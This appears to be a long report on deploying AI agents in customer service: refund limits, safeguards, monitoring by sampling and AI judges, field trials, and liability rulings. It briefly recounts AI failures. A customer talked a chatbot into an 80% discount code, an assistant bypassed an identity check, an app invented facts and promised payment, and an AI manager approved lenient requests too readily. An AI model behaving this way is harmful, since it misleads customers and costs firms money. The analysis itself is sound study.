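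Wider powers make an AI agent more useful but increase the possible loss. Suppose 200 people a day use a flaw to claim false refunds, and the firm takes three days to notice. If the agent can refund up to $100 per claim, the firm loses as much as $60,000. If the limit is $500, the agent can settle many more honest claims without a person, but the loss could reach $300,000. Capping total refunds at $5,000 a day would hold the loss to $15,000 in either case. But if a warehouse fire delayed thousands of parcels, the same cap would send most of the honest claims to staff.

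### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Limits in ordinary software are the most dependable safeguard because customers can't talk a program into ignoring them. If the refund tool rejects anything above $100, the model can't issue a larger refund, whatever a customer tells it. But such a limit doesn't check whether an $80 refund is deserved.

Software can also control the order of steps. *Beyond IVR* (2026) found that AI agents followed procedures more reliably when they received their instructions according to a structured workflow than when they had one fixed set of instructions. Yu and colleagues studied a narrower control, in which software submits a form only after the customer has confirmed the details. With this control, GPT-5.4 got both the result and the procedure right in 21% of tasks, compared with 1% when it could submit forms itself. But nearly all of that difference came from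 rules about submission. Without those rules, the figure for direct submission was 18%, and chance could explain the remaining gap. The control enforced one step and had no clear effect on the others, such as telling customers about their rights.

Identity checks should also run outside the model, as they do in an ordinary password reset, so that nobody can get past them by persuading the AI agent. The evidence for this comes mostly from failures such as Meta's, where the assistant could bypass the check. A strict check locks out some honest customers, such as those who have lost both their phone and access to their old email address. These customers need help from a human employee, who can also be deceived.

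Requiring a person's approval limits large losses if that person has the time and information to judge the case. In the Taobao experiment, human supervisors did least well when an alert brought them in after the customer was already frustrated. A second AI system is a weaker check. In a later phase of Project Vend, Anthropic made another AI agent the shop's chief executive, and it approved requests for lenient treatment far more often than it refused them. The shop largely stopped losing money in that phase, which Anthropic attributed partly to newer models and to procedures such as checking costs before quoting a price.

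Firms can also test an AI agent before customers use it. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests the agent that handles questions about cards. For four versions that had already served customers, scores from simulated conversations closely tracked scores from real ones. Nubank then used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a new model. In a live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

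This is some of the best evidence that simulation helps despite its faults, because Nubank checked the results on real customers. But four versions is a small sample, and two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the simulator. The simulated tools also can't reveal flaws in the bank's real systems.

Some firms pay outsiders to look for such flaws. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards after a few weekends of testing customer-service chatbots. One type of flaw let a stranger make a company send a fraudulent email from its own support address.

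After launch, managers can read a random sample of conversations. This finds common mistakes quickly but can easily miss rare ones. The table shows the chance that a sample contains at least one mistake.

| How often the mistake occurs | 300 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% |

At 45,000 conversations a week, a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 conversations affects 45 customers a week, but a reviewer who reads 300 conversations will probably miss it. Firms can make catching it more likely by reading every conversation that ended in a large refund or a change of email address.

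Another option is to have an AI system score every conversation. When Yu and colleagues compared their AI judge with a human expert on 120 conversations, the judge flagged 89% of the conversations in which the expert found a violation. But the expert also found violations in about 30% of the conversations the judge passed. Most of the test conversations contained a violation, so that share would be lower at a firm where violations are rare. The researchers had used the same 120 conversations to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones. A firm that relies on such a judge still needs people to read some of the conversations the judge passes.

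## What happens to customers when AI replaces people

A benchmark measures whether an AI agent handles a case correctly. It doesn't measure how many real customers give up, call back, complain or take their business elsewhere, and the figures firms usually track can leave out most of this.

### What a containment rate hides

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a firm and an AI agent answers all of them first. It passes 300 to human agents. Of the other 700, 450 get their problem solved and 250 give up. The containment rate is 70%, but the AI agent has solved only 45% of the problems.

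Repeat contacts often don't reveal the 250 failures. Suppose 100 of these customers try again within a week, 40 by chat and 60 by telephone. The 150 who never come back can't be distinguished from satisfied customers. If the chat and telephone systems don't share records, the chat report shows 40 repeat contacts among 700 customers, or about 6%, even though 36% still had a problem.

Surveys can miss the same people. If the firm surveys customers only after chats that the system has labelled complete, it hears from the 450 but not from the 250 who closed the window. If the 450 would give an average rating of 4.5 out of five and the 250 would give 1.5, the firm sees 4.5, while the average for all 700 would be about 3.4. Sending the survey to everyone only partly corrects this if dissatisfied customers reply less often. If a fifth of the 450 reply but only one in 25 of the 250, the average is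 4.2.

Some people who give up find help elsewhere. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found they were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool for a service problem as the company's own chatbot. An outside tool can explain how to reset a router but can't issue a refund the company owes.

Customers gave up on human service too, so the 250 also don't prove that the AI agent made service worse. Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 callers used to hang up while on hold, and that human agents solved 82% of the other 850 problems, or 697. That was the rate at the software company in *Generative AI at Work* before it introduced its assistant. With the AI agent, the total is 450 plus whatever human agents solve among the 300 cases they receive. If they solve 80% of those, the total is 690, almost the same as before. But if nobody used to hang up, human agents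 would have solved 820 problems, and the AI agent leaves 130 more customers without a solution. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires comparing similar customers who got different kinds of service.

### Debt collectors in China

The most detailed comparison of this kind is *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which uses records from 2021 to 2023 from a Chinese online lender that had both human and AI callers chase late payments. The AI callers had an obviously synthetic voice. They sorted each answer into one of seven categories and replied from a script, so they were much simpler than the AI agents of 2026.

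Each month the lender set aside a random tenth of its larger newly overdue debts. AI callers handled half of these until the fifth day, when people took over, and people handled the other half from the start. Choi and colleagues measured how much of the overdue sum the lender recovered, counting later payments for slightly less. By day 5 the lender had recovered 12 percentage points less from the borrowers whom AI had called. Human calls then narrowed the gap to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but it hardly shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers who started with AI were also one to two points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

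Human callers rang more often, but this doesn't fully explain their better results. On the first call they answered, borrowers who spoke to AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay that day than those who spoke to a person. They also broke more of the promises they made. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

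The lender's rules also allow a comparison that comes closer to testing the effect of losing access to a person. Debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay stayed with AI callers almost permanently, while people took over larger debts by day 6. Borrowers just below and just above 300 yuan should be much alike. AI callers had also started on about 80% of the debts just above that amount, so the later difference between the two groups mostly reflects whether a person ever took over.

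| Time overdue | Shortfall when AI made the first calls and people took over | Shortfall when AI kept the debt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 12 points | Not comparable |
| 30 days | 0.8 points | 9 points |
| 1 year | About 0.8 points | About 5 points |

In the long run, the shortfall in the last column was largest for borrowers with low credit scores, who probably needed more than a reminder. Part of the shortfall may be because human callers phoned two to four times as often as AI in the first 25 days.

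These results measure what the lender wanted. Prompt payment can help borrowers too, because the lender reported them to credit agencies after 90 days. But the median borrower paid late charges of only 0.2% of the overdue sum, so a short delay cost little, and a caller who shames someone into borrowing from relatives may not have helped them. The study shows that people respond differently to a human voice, but it is much weaker evidence that hearing one makes them better off.

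*Personal Communication in an Automated World* (2025) also found lasting effects of human contact. Late borrowers who spoke with a bank employee were more likely to clear their debt than those who didn't, and less likely to fall behind again. People who answer the phone may already be more willing to pay. However, the bank assigned its employees at random, and borrowers responded better to those with likeable voices, which is harder to explain by borrowers' willingness to pay.

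### Sales calls and online shopping

Customers may also behave differently because they know they are talking to a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 borrowers to a strictly structured sales call, from either a chatbot or a person, offering a loan renewal. The chatbot sold as much as proficient human workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when customers weren't told what it was, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot.

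The chatbot was equally competent in both cases, but customers who knew it was a chatbot thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues found that the penalty was smaller if the disclosure came late in the call or the customer had used AI before. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so the penalty may well be smaller now. It still gives firms a reason to delay disclosure, which is one argument for laws that specify when they must disclose. A lost sale doesn't necessarily harm the customer, who may have been right to turn down the loan.

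Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, tested a language-model chatbot at a large international shopping site in September and October 2023. It answered questions from shoppers who hadn't bought yet. In the main experiment, which covered 44,614 shoppers, the chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with an automatic notice that no service was available. The site reserved its human agents for people who had already ordered, so the experiment didn't compare the chatbot with human agents.

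Two other groups, which Fang and colleagues describe in an appendix, are more useful here. Human agents alone served one group. In the other, the chatbot answered first and passed unresolved questions to human agents. The figures below are calculated from the reported effects and group sizes.

| Who answered | Shoppers | Average spending | Share who bought something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15,457 | $1.69 | 6.0% |
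| Human agents | 15,579 | $1.89 | 7.4% |
| Chatbot | 29,157 | $1.96 | 7.3% |
| Chatbot, then human agents if needed | 14,888 | $2.11 | 7.8% |

The chatbot alone did about as well as people alone. Average spending was about 15 cents, or 7.5%, higher when the chatbot could pass customers to a person. The margin of error is roughly 20 cents either way, so the difference could easily be chance, although supporters of human access would expect an increase.

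Shoppers did not seem to regret what the chatbot had helped them buy. They returned about as many orders as shoppers who had no help, and they rated their purchases slightly higher. Two of the paper's authors consulted for the company during the project, and another was its employee. The researchers had no access to the conversations, so they couldn't check whether the chatbot's answers were true.

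The same company tried AI on a task where the customer's interest was opposed to the firm's. When a shopper asks their bank to reverse a card payment, the seller can contest the request. Sellers had left more than half of these disputes unanswered, and a handful of outsourced workers could prepare only a few of the rest carefully. In a trial involving about 30,000 shoppers, an AI agent that gathered evidence and wrote the defence raised the sellers' success rate by 15%, according to the company's own analysts. Shoppers received fewer refunds as a result, and nothing published shows how many of the lost claims were honest. A firm can use the same technology to pay valid claims faster or to fight them harder, and a measure of the firm's success will rise in both cases.

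### Job interviews with a human decision

Some of the best evidence in favour of AI comes from recruitment. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment company filling real jobs. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, reports a sample of 67,056 applications. Of these, 53,660 were assigned to either an AI or a human interviewer, and the remaining applicants could choose.

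Applicants the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer, and they were also more likely to start the job and stay at least a month. The people hired were no less productive. Jabarian and Henkel attribute this to consistency. The AI covered the same topics with everyone while still responding to what each applicant said, so recruiters had more relevant information to judge. Professional recruiters had predicted that AI would do worse, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), which reproduces an earlier summary of the experiment.

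eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer. Easier scheduling may be the reason. About 7% of the AI interviews had technical faults. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review AI interviews as interviews held by a colleague, so some of the human work shifted to review instead of disappearing.

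Human recruiters made every hiring decision in this experiment, whether a person or an AI had interviewed the applicant. The customer-service equivalent would be an AI agent that records the details of a disputed bill and a human agent who decides the dispute. The results support that arrangement but offer little guidance on what happens when the AI agent also makes the decision and nobody reviews it. The comparison is also limited because an applicant wants to give information, whereas a customer disputing a bill wants the company to change something.

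### Trials that kept a person within reach

The largest trial in ordinary customer service is the Taobao experiment of August 2024, in which human agents supervised an AI agent. It covered 680,676 chats in 17 days. Wang and colleagues found that the AI agent shortened the average chat and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem. But in the routine chats the AI agent was allowed to handle, customers gave substantially lower ratings than similar customers gave human agents.

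Human agents who supervised the AI agent finished their own chats slightly faster and got better ratings for them, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. Customers with unusual problems therefore gained a little from automation, while those with simple problems, whom people usually expect to gain, were less satisfied. Because so few chats were routine, an average over all chats would mostly reflect the improvement in the rest.

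Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, thinks the supervisors made less effort with frustrated customers because they knew how hard it is to turn such a conversation round. By then, she says, human intervention may not work at all. How soon customers can leave the AI agent therefore matters as much as whether they can. Research at QUT, an Australian university, found that customers were more likely to become aggressive if they learned only after a chatbot had failed that a human employee could help. A firm that hides this option until the end may meet its own definition of access and still pass angrier customers to its staff.

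The main evidence that AI can reduce complaints comes from a telephone company that replaced its phone menu with a voice system that understood speech. *Voice-based AI in call center customer service* compares customers' behaviour under the two. At first, callers spent longer with the new system and asked for a person more often, but both effects faded. Complaints fell and stayed lower. The result supports Altman's argument that AI is better than phone menus. It doesn't show that AI is better than people, because the system replaced another machine and callers could still ask for human service.

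Customers' accounts suggest why they might want both chatbots and human agents. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) asked 400 people to describe a recent contact with one or the other. Chatbots answered sooner, but human agents solved problems much more reliably. People may have taken harder problems to human agents, which would make the real difference in reliability even larger. The chatbots they remembered will also have included many older, scripted ones.

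### Complaints, departures and surveys

Complaints can fall while service gets worse if a firm makes it harder to reach anyone, so complaint figures may be no better a guide than ratings. A customer has to find out how to complain, and an AI agent may be the only thing that answers. In a survey by Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer experience, 31% of British consumers said they tell the company nothing after a bad experience, according to CXM's *Qualtrics’ UK Consumer Research Highlights Low Trust in AI*. Many of the rest probably only give a low rating.

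An ombudsman, an independent body that settles disputes between customers and firms, hears about an even smaller share of customers' problems. It normally takes a case only after the firm has had a chance to resolve it, so people who gave up during the chat don't appear in its records. Ombudsmen also tend to sort complaints by firm and product rather than by whether software or a person first handled them. A sudden rise in complaints soon after a firm removes its telephone line would be worth investigating, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that customers are content.

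Departures are just as hard to interpret. Customers on fixed contracts can't leave, those who do leave may be moving house, and few firms publish departures by type of service. In the same British survey, people said that 44% of bad experiences led them to cut their spending. The later missed payments in the Chinese debt study are rare evidence of what people did after dealing with AI, rather than what they said they would do.

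Most of the many surveys about AI customer service come from companies that sell something related to it. Parloa, which makes AI agents for customer service, commissioned a poll of 1,001 American adults in spring 2026. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents had tried to get round a chatbot, often by shouting "human" or "person" into the phone, and 17% had resorted to swearing. More than half would give an automated system only three minutes. Just 13.6% trusted AI with a complicated request, while 30.4% didn't trust it at all.

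The poll also makes a case for buying something better, which may explain why an AI company published it. Parloa (2026) stresses that nearly one in three respondents would switch brands to avoid being put on hold, which is an argument against understaffed human service as much as against AI. In Parloa's *Consumer Patience Index 2026* (2026), 93% say phone menus fail to solve their problems consistently. Much of the anger is therefore aimed at the old technology that Parloa's product would replace.

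In the poll's most favourable result for AI, 84.9% said they would keep using automated support if it consistently solved their problems, according to Parloa's *How many customers is your CX system costing you?* Tangermann describes what seems to be the same result as support for a system that succeeds nine times out of ten. Almost anyone would accept such a system, so we can infer little from this result about existing ones. The poll also doesn't support Tangermann's headline, because it asked people what they would do and didn't observe anyone leaving.

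Other surveys are similarly mixed. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service got no benefit from it. The rest got some benefit, but Home of Direct Commerce's *AI cynicism threatens loyalty*, which covers the same research, reports that only 35% worldwide say AI support solves their problem. A quick answer about where to send a form, for example, can be useful without solving the problem. The 35% is far below the 63% to 84% that Salesforce has published for its own AI agent. The populations and the technology differ, but a gap in that direction would be expected if vendors count silent customers as satisfied even when those customers don't consider their problem solved.

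ConsumerAffairs' *Customer service AI bots not ready for prime time, survey suggests* describes a survey in which nearly nine in ten people said that removing human support made them less loyal to a brand. In the same survey, 44% said they always try self-service first and another 50% said they sometimes do. People apparently want to use the machine and have a person available if it fails. The surveys are consistent enough on this point to take seriously, but they can't show how much harm the lack of a person does.

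### Customers who differ from the average

Average customer satisfaction can stay steady while service gets worse for a small group, as may have happened at Klarna. Some studies report results separately for particular kinds of customer.

Some of the evidence on older customers is positive. *Effects of voice based AI in customer service*, an earlier version of the telephone-company study, found that complaints fell more among older customers and among women, perhaps because saying what you want is easier than remembering which of nine options to press. This is compatible with the finding that GPT-4o completed fewer test tasks for people aged 55 and over, since a system can serve older people worse than younger ones and still serve them better than a phone menu does. In Qualtrics' *The future of customer service*, younger customers were harder to satisfy on whether the service had understood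 them. AI scored much better for friendliness than for understanding, and Qualtrics warns that friendliness without understanding can seem patronising.

AI can provide service to people who don't speak the firm's main language and would otherwise get almost none. The shopping site in Fang and colleagues' study served many of its customers through English-speaking human agents in the Philippines, because native speakers for each market cost about three times as much. In October 2023 it gave some of these agents live AI translation. In a trial with about 200,000 customers who didn't speak English, satisfaction rose by 5.2%, according to the company's analysts, who did not publish a margin of error. Customers in both groups dealt with a person, so this is evidence for using AI to assist human agents. The trial did not cover people who speak English with an accent or in a dialect that a model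 handles poorly.

Newcomers may benefit more than experienced customers. The shopping site's chatbot raised sales by about 28% among people who had bought little in the previous month and by about 7% among frequent buyers, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. People who know a site well need less help, but inexperienced shoppers may also be easier to persuade, and sales figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

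The Chinese lender's AI callers had less to offer people in financial trouble. If a borrower asked for more time, the AI could extend the deadline only to the end of the day. If the borrower had no money, it might suggest borrowing from family or friends. It could also mention the possibility of contacting the borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues. After such a call, a borrower who has lost a job is left under pressure and still has no way to pay. Human callers may be no kinder, and better repayment after their calls doesn't show that distressed borrowers got better terms. To judge that, a lender would have to count payment plans, complaints and later defaults among the people who said they couldn't pay.

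Disabled customers are largely missing from this research. Text chat with an AI agent could help someone who is deaf or can't easily speak, and an AI agent that reads a bill aloud could help someone who can't see it. But a voice system may cut off a caller who stammers, and a chat that closes after two minutes may exclude someone who types slowly. These examples suggest large effects in both directions, but the experiments so far don't show how large. Firms often don't know which customers are disabled, and many customers would rather not say, so researchers have to ask them separately and in confidence.

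### How little evidence concerns access to a person

Most of these trials varied who answered the customer, but very few varied whether a customer having trouble with the AI could reach a person. Critics of automation fear the loss of that option most, and California's law addresses it.

| Study | What differed between the groups | Did access to a person differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, random groups | AI or people made the first calls | Only for the first few days |
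| Choi and colleagues, small debts | AI kept the debt or people took over | Yes, but the lender decided |
| Luo and colleagues | Chatbot or person, disclosed or not | No test of escalation |
| Fang and colleagues | Nobody, people, chatbot, or chatbot with escalation | Yes, for shoppers who hadn't bought |
| Jabarian and Henkel | AI or human interviewer | No, people decided in every group |
| Wang and colleagues | People, or an AI agent under supervision | No, a person could always step in |
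| *Voice-based AI in call center customer service* | Phone menu or voice AI | No, callers could ask for a person |

No published field experiment appears to have given customers with a service problem the same AI agent and randomly varied whether they could insist on a person. Two comparisons come close, and both favour keeping people involved, but one concerns small debts that a lender wanted repaid, and the difference in the other could be due to chance. The claim that customers are harmed by losing the option of a person is plausible and fits what they say in surveys. Both that claim and the claim that a good enough AI agent makes the option unnecessary are still largely untested.

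A firm could run the missing trial without much new technology. Every customer would start with the same AI agent. One group would have a button that connects them to a person at any time, another would reach a person only if the AI agent escalated the case, and a third would have no access to a person during that contact. The firm would exclude emergencies, fraud and hardship cases, and would review every unsolved case in the third group after a week so that nobody lost money permanently. It could also give half of the human agents the same permissions as the AI agent and let the other half make exceptions. Comparing the two halves would show whether customers benefit from talking to a person or from that person's authority to make exceptions.

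For a reliable result, the firm has to assign each customer, rather than each contact, to a group, because someone who fails in the chat may phone an hour later and land in a different group. It also has to give each group its own human agents, in proportion to the group's size. Otherwise, customers with a button would have an unusually short wait because the others couldn't join the queue, and access to a person would look better than it would be if everyone had it.

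A month later, researchers would contact a random sample from every group, including people who had closed the chat, and pay them a little to reply. They would ask whether the problem was solved, how long it took and what the customer did next, then check refunds and corrections against the firm's records. They would also track complaints, repeat contacts in every channel and customer departures over the following year.

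The sample doesn't have to be enormous. Suppose one customer in ten really needs a person, and access raises that customer's chance of a solution from 40% to 70%. Over all customers, the difference is only 3 percentage points. If about 70% of all problems get solved, a standard approximation gives the number of replies needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference:

n ≈ 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,700

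Salesforce's AI agent handled more conversations than that in a day. Separate results for a vulnerable population require more replies. If 5% of customers are disabled, for example, the firm would need about 75,000 replies in each group to detect a difference of the same size among disabled customers, unless it deliberately sampled more of them.

From January 2027, a large firm can't lawfully run the third group on Californian customers during business hours, but AB 1609 makes another comparison possible. A firm that had made human agents hard to reach will have to give its Californian customers access to them, and it may leave access unchanged in other states. Researchers could then compare changes in problems solved, refunds and customers leaving in California with changes elsewhere over the same months. The comparison will fail if firms improve access for everyone, and it depends on companies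 sharing their records, which the law doesn't require.

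## Who answers for an AI agent's mistakes

An AI agent has no money to pay compensation and no job to lose, so people have to answer for its mistakes. The firm has to establish which of its managers, staff or suppliers was responsible. Someone must also compensate the customer, and someone must find and correct the fault before it affects more customers. A firm can do one of these without the others. Air Canada, for example, noted an error in its chatbot so that it could be corrected, but refused to pay the customer the chatbot had misled.

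### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought a flight to Toronto and later a return flight, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. But Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel, as stated on a page that the chatbot's answer linked to. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of that answer. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

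Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated it as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes a loss. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline was negligent, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and caused a loss.

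Tribunal member Christopher Rivers accepted all five points. He saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another, or know which part to believe. He inferred the airline's carelessness largely from the contradiction between the two parts, and did not examine how the airline had built or tested the chatbot. A firm with good evidence that it had tested its chatbot might therefore do better in a similar case.

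Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Later accounts often present this as the airline's own argument, but it is his summary. He called the argument a remarkable submission and rejected it because the chatbot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

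He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fares including taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The tribunal made two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88.

### How much the ruling settles

Courts don't have to follow a small-claims ruling such as *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, which the legal academic Hedley (2024) called a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, says the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from a small claims court.

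The ruling also leaves open whether contract terms could protect a firm, because Air Canada relied on its terms but never produced them. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked. The customer's conversation with it took place before ChatGPT appeared, and the ruling does not discuss the unpredictability of language models. The technology lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, sees the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. But it is still the usual starting point. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, began with it in October when they advised South African companies.

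The best-known later rulings concern general AI services, not customer service. On 9 June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for AI summaries in its search results that falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

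A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A user had asked an AI app about university admissions, and it invented a campus. When he challenged it, the app promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost. Sixth Tone reports that the court ruled that an AI system has no legal status of its own and can't make a binding promise, and that the developer had not authorised it to speak for the company. The lawyer Liang explains in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service, so a provider is liable for an error only if it was at fault, and clear warnings to users help its defence.

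A shop that installs an AI agent to explain its own prices has chosen to speak through it, so the Hangzhou ruling, which concerned the developer of a general question-answering tool, doesn't excuse the shop. People's Daily's *AI客服承诺不实怎么办* (2026) reports that the China Consumers Association makes the same distinction. The association regards the answers of a firm's own AI agent as part of the firm's service, but tells consumers to confirm with the seller anything they learn from an outside AI tool. It was responding to complaints about firms that disowned their AI agents' promises. In one, a used-car platform's AI told a buyer that the price of 28,700 yuan included transfer and registration fees. After the buyer paid a 2,000 yuan deposit, a salesperson asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer.

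### When a promise binds the firm

A firm may have to keep a promise it never authorised. Suppose a shop assistant at the returns desk agrees to exchange a coat, although the manager has privately forbidden exchanges that day. Lawyers distinguish actual authority, which is the power the firm has granted its representative, from apparent authority, which is the power the firm's conduct leads other people reasonably to believe the representative has. The assistant has no actual authority to exchange the coat, but does have apparent authority, because the shop put the assistant at the returns desk and the customer can't know about the manager's instruction. That apparent authority doesn't extend to selling the building.

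The impression that an AI agent has authority to make a promise has to come from the firm. An agent that tells a customer it may give 80% off doesn't create that authority just by claiming it. But the firm has put its name on the chat window and invited customers to ask about prices there, which Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* is enough for customers to rely on what they're told. Firms choose, configure and monitor these systems, while customers can't tell which promises the firm has authorised. She also thinks standard disclaimers shouldn't protect a firm that presents a chatbot as its official service channel.

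Her main example shows the limits of this argument. According to an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026, a customer spent an hour persuading a small British business's AI chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. At 80% the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. After wearing down the chatbot for an hour and seeing the code fail, the customer had good reason to doubt that the firm had agreed to the discount. A customer who gets an unprompted offer of 10% has a much stronger claim. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a car dealer withdrew a buy-back offer from its chatbot in June 2026 that was too generous. By the same reasoning, a customer's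 claim to such an offer would depend on whether the price looked plausible.

Li Peiran, a judge's assistant at a Beijing court, described a similar test in 北京日报's *电商智能客服的承诺算不算数？* (2026). A clear and specific promise from a shop's own AI agent, such as a full refund for goods damaged in transit, can become part of the contract, but a vague assurance that the shop will do its best does not. If the agent's answer contains an obvious error that the customer noticed or should have noticed, the customer can't make the shop bear the whole cost.

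Apparent authority doesn't fit software perfectly. The doctrine traditionally involves two legal persons, and the American Law Institute takes the view in its summary of agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), that a computer program can't be anyone's representative. Hinojosa replies that courts can apply the doctrine without treating AI as a person. They can also do what the Canadian tribunal did and treat the AI agent's words as the firm's own, like a price on a label, which leads to much the same result. Most American states already have a law that lets software form a contract without a person reviewing it.

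Which legal doctrine applies affects what the customer gets. Suppose an AI agent offers a $1,000 sofa for $700, and the customer accepts and pays $40 to have their old sofa taken away. If the promise is binding, the shop must supply the sofa for $700 or pay the $300 difference. If the customer can prove only negligent misrepresentation, the shop may owe just the wasted $40, or nothing if it was careful.

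### What regulators have done

Few people will sue over sums like these. Moffatt waited 15 months after the conversation for a ruling worth $812. A regulator can act for many customers at once, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has the clearest position. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says firms are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. It says firms should test the agent before using it, have someone with suitable experience review its conversations regularly, and correct problems quickly. For refunds, the reviewer should check that the agent's decisions reflect the law, the firm's own terms and any extended returns period.

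The guidance isn't binding, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but firms must still follow the consumer law behind it. The CMA can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Since April 2025 it has also been able to order redress without first going to court, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

American regulators have been less consistent. In June 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in consumer finance* warned banks that chatbots must comply with the same laws as the processes they replace, and that banks may be liable if they don't. Among other things, these laws require banks to respond to customers' disputes and questions. The bureau has since changed leadership. In its *Semi-Annual Report* for the period to December 2025, the acting director describes an effort to reverse what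 he calls his predecessors' abuses and overreach. The laws on disputes still apply, but banks have less reason to expect the bureau to enforce them strictly.

States and cities may do more. California prosecutors will be able to seek penalties under AB 1609 from January. Brinsa describes New York City's proposed customer-service rules as an attempt to treat automated service as deceptive when it leaves customers without help.

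### What the firm can recover from its vendor

A firm that has compensated a customer for an AI agent's mistake may try to recover the money from the vendor that supplied the agent. The customer normally has a contract only with the firm, the firm has one with the vendor, and the vendor may have one with the company that developed the language model. Each contract can allow one party to pass the cost to the next, or prevent it from doing so.

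Business software contracts commonly prevent the client from recovering most of its losses from the vendor. They often limit the vendor's total liability to the fees the client paid in the previous 12 months, exclude lost profits, and make the client responsible for its own instructions and help pages. The shop with 50,000 contacts a year, whose AI agent resolves 65% of them at $0.99 each, pays the vendor $32,175 a year. If a flaw lets people claim $60,000 in false refunds, the shop bears at least $27,825 under such a limit, even if the vendor admits full fault. Intercom's promise to reverse its charge when a customer returns for more help covers only the $0.99, not the customer's loss. A large bank can negotiate a higher limit, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard terms.

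Deciding who was at fault may be harder than dividing the cost. Suppose an AI agent refuses a valid return. The shop may have left an old policy on its help pages, the vendor's search software may have retrieved the wrong page, or the model may have misread the right one. The shop controls its help pages and the vendor controls the search software, but neither fully controls the model, although both chose to rely on it. A sensible contract would therefore require the vendor to record the instructions, documents and model version behind each decision, and to show the shop that record in a dispute.

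Product liability law won't help customers much. New EU rules for defective products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 cover software and don't require the victim to prove negligence. But they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a refund that an AI agent wrongly refused.

### The moral crumple zone

Inside the firm, blame can fall on someone who had little to do with the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having limited control over it, and this protects the system and its makers.

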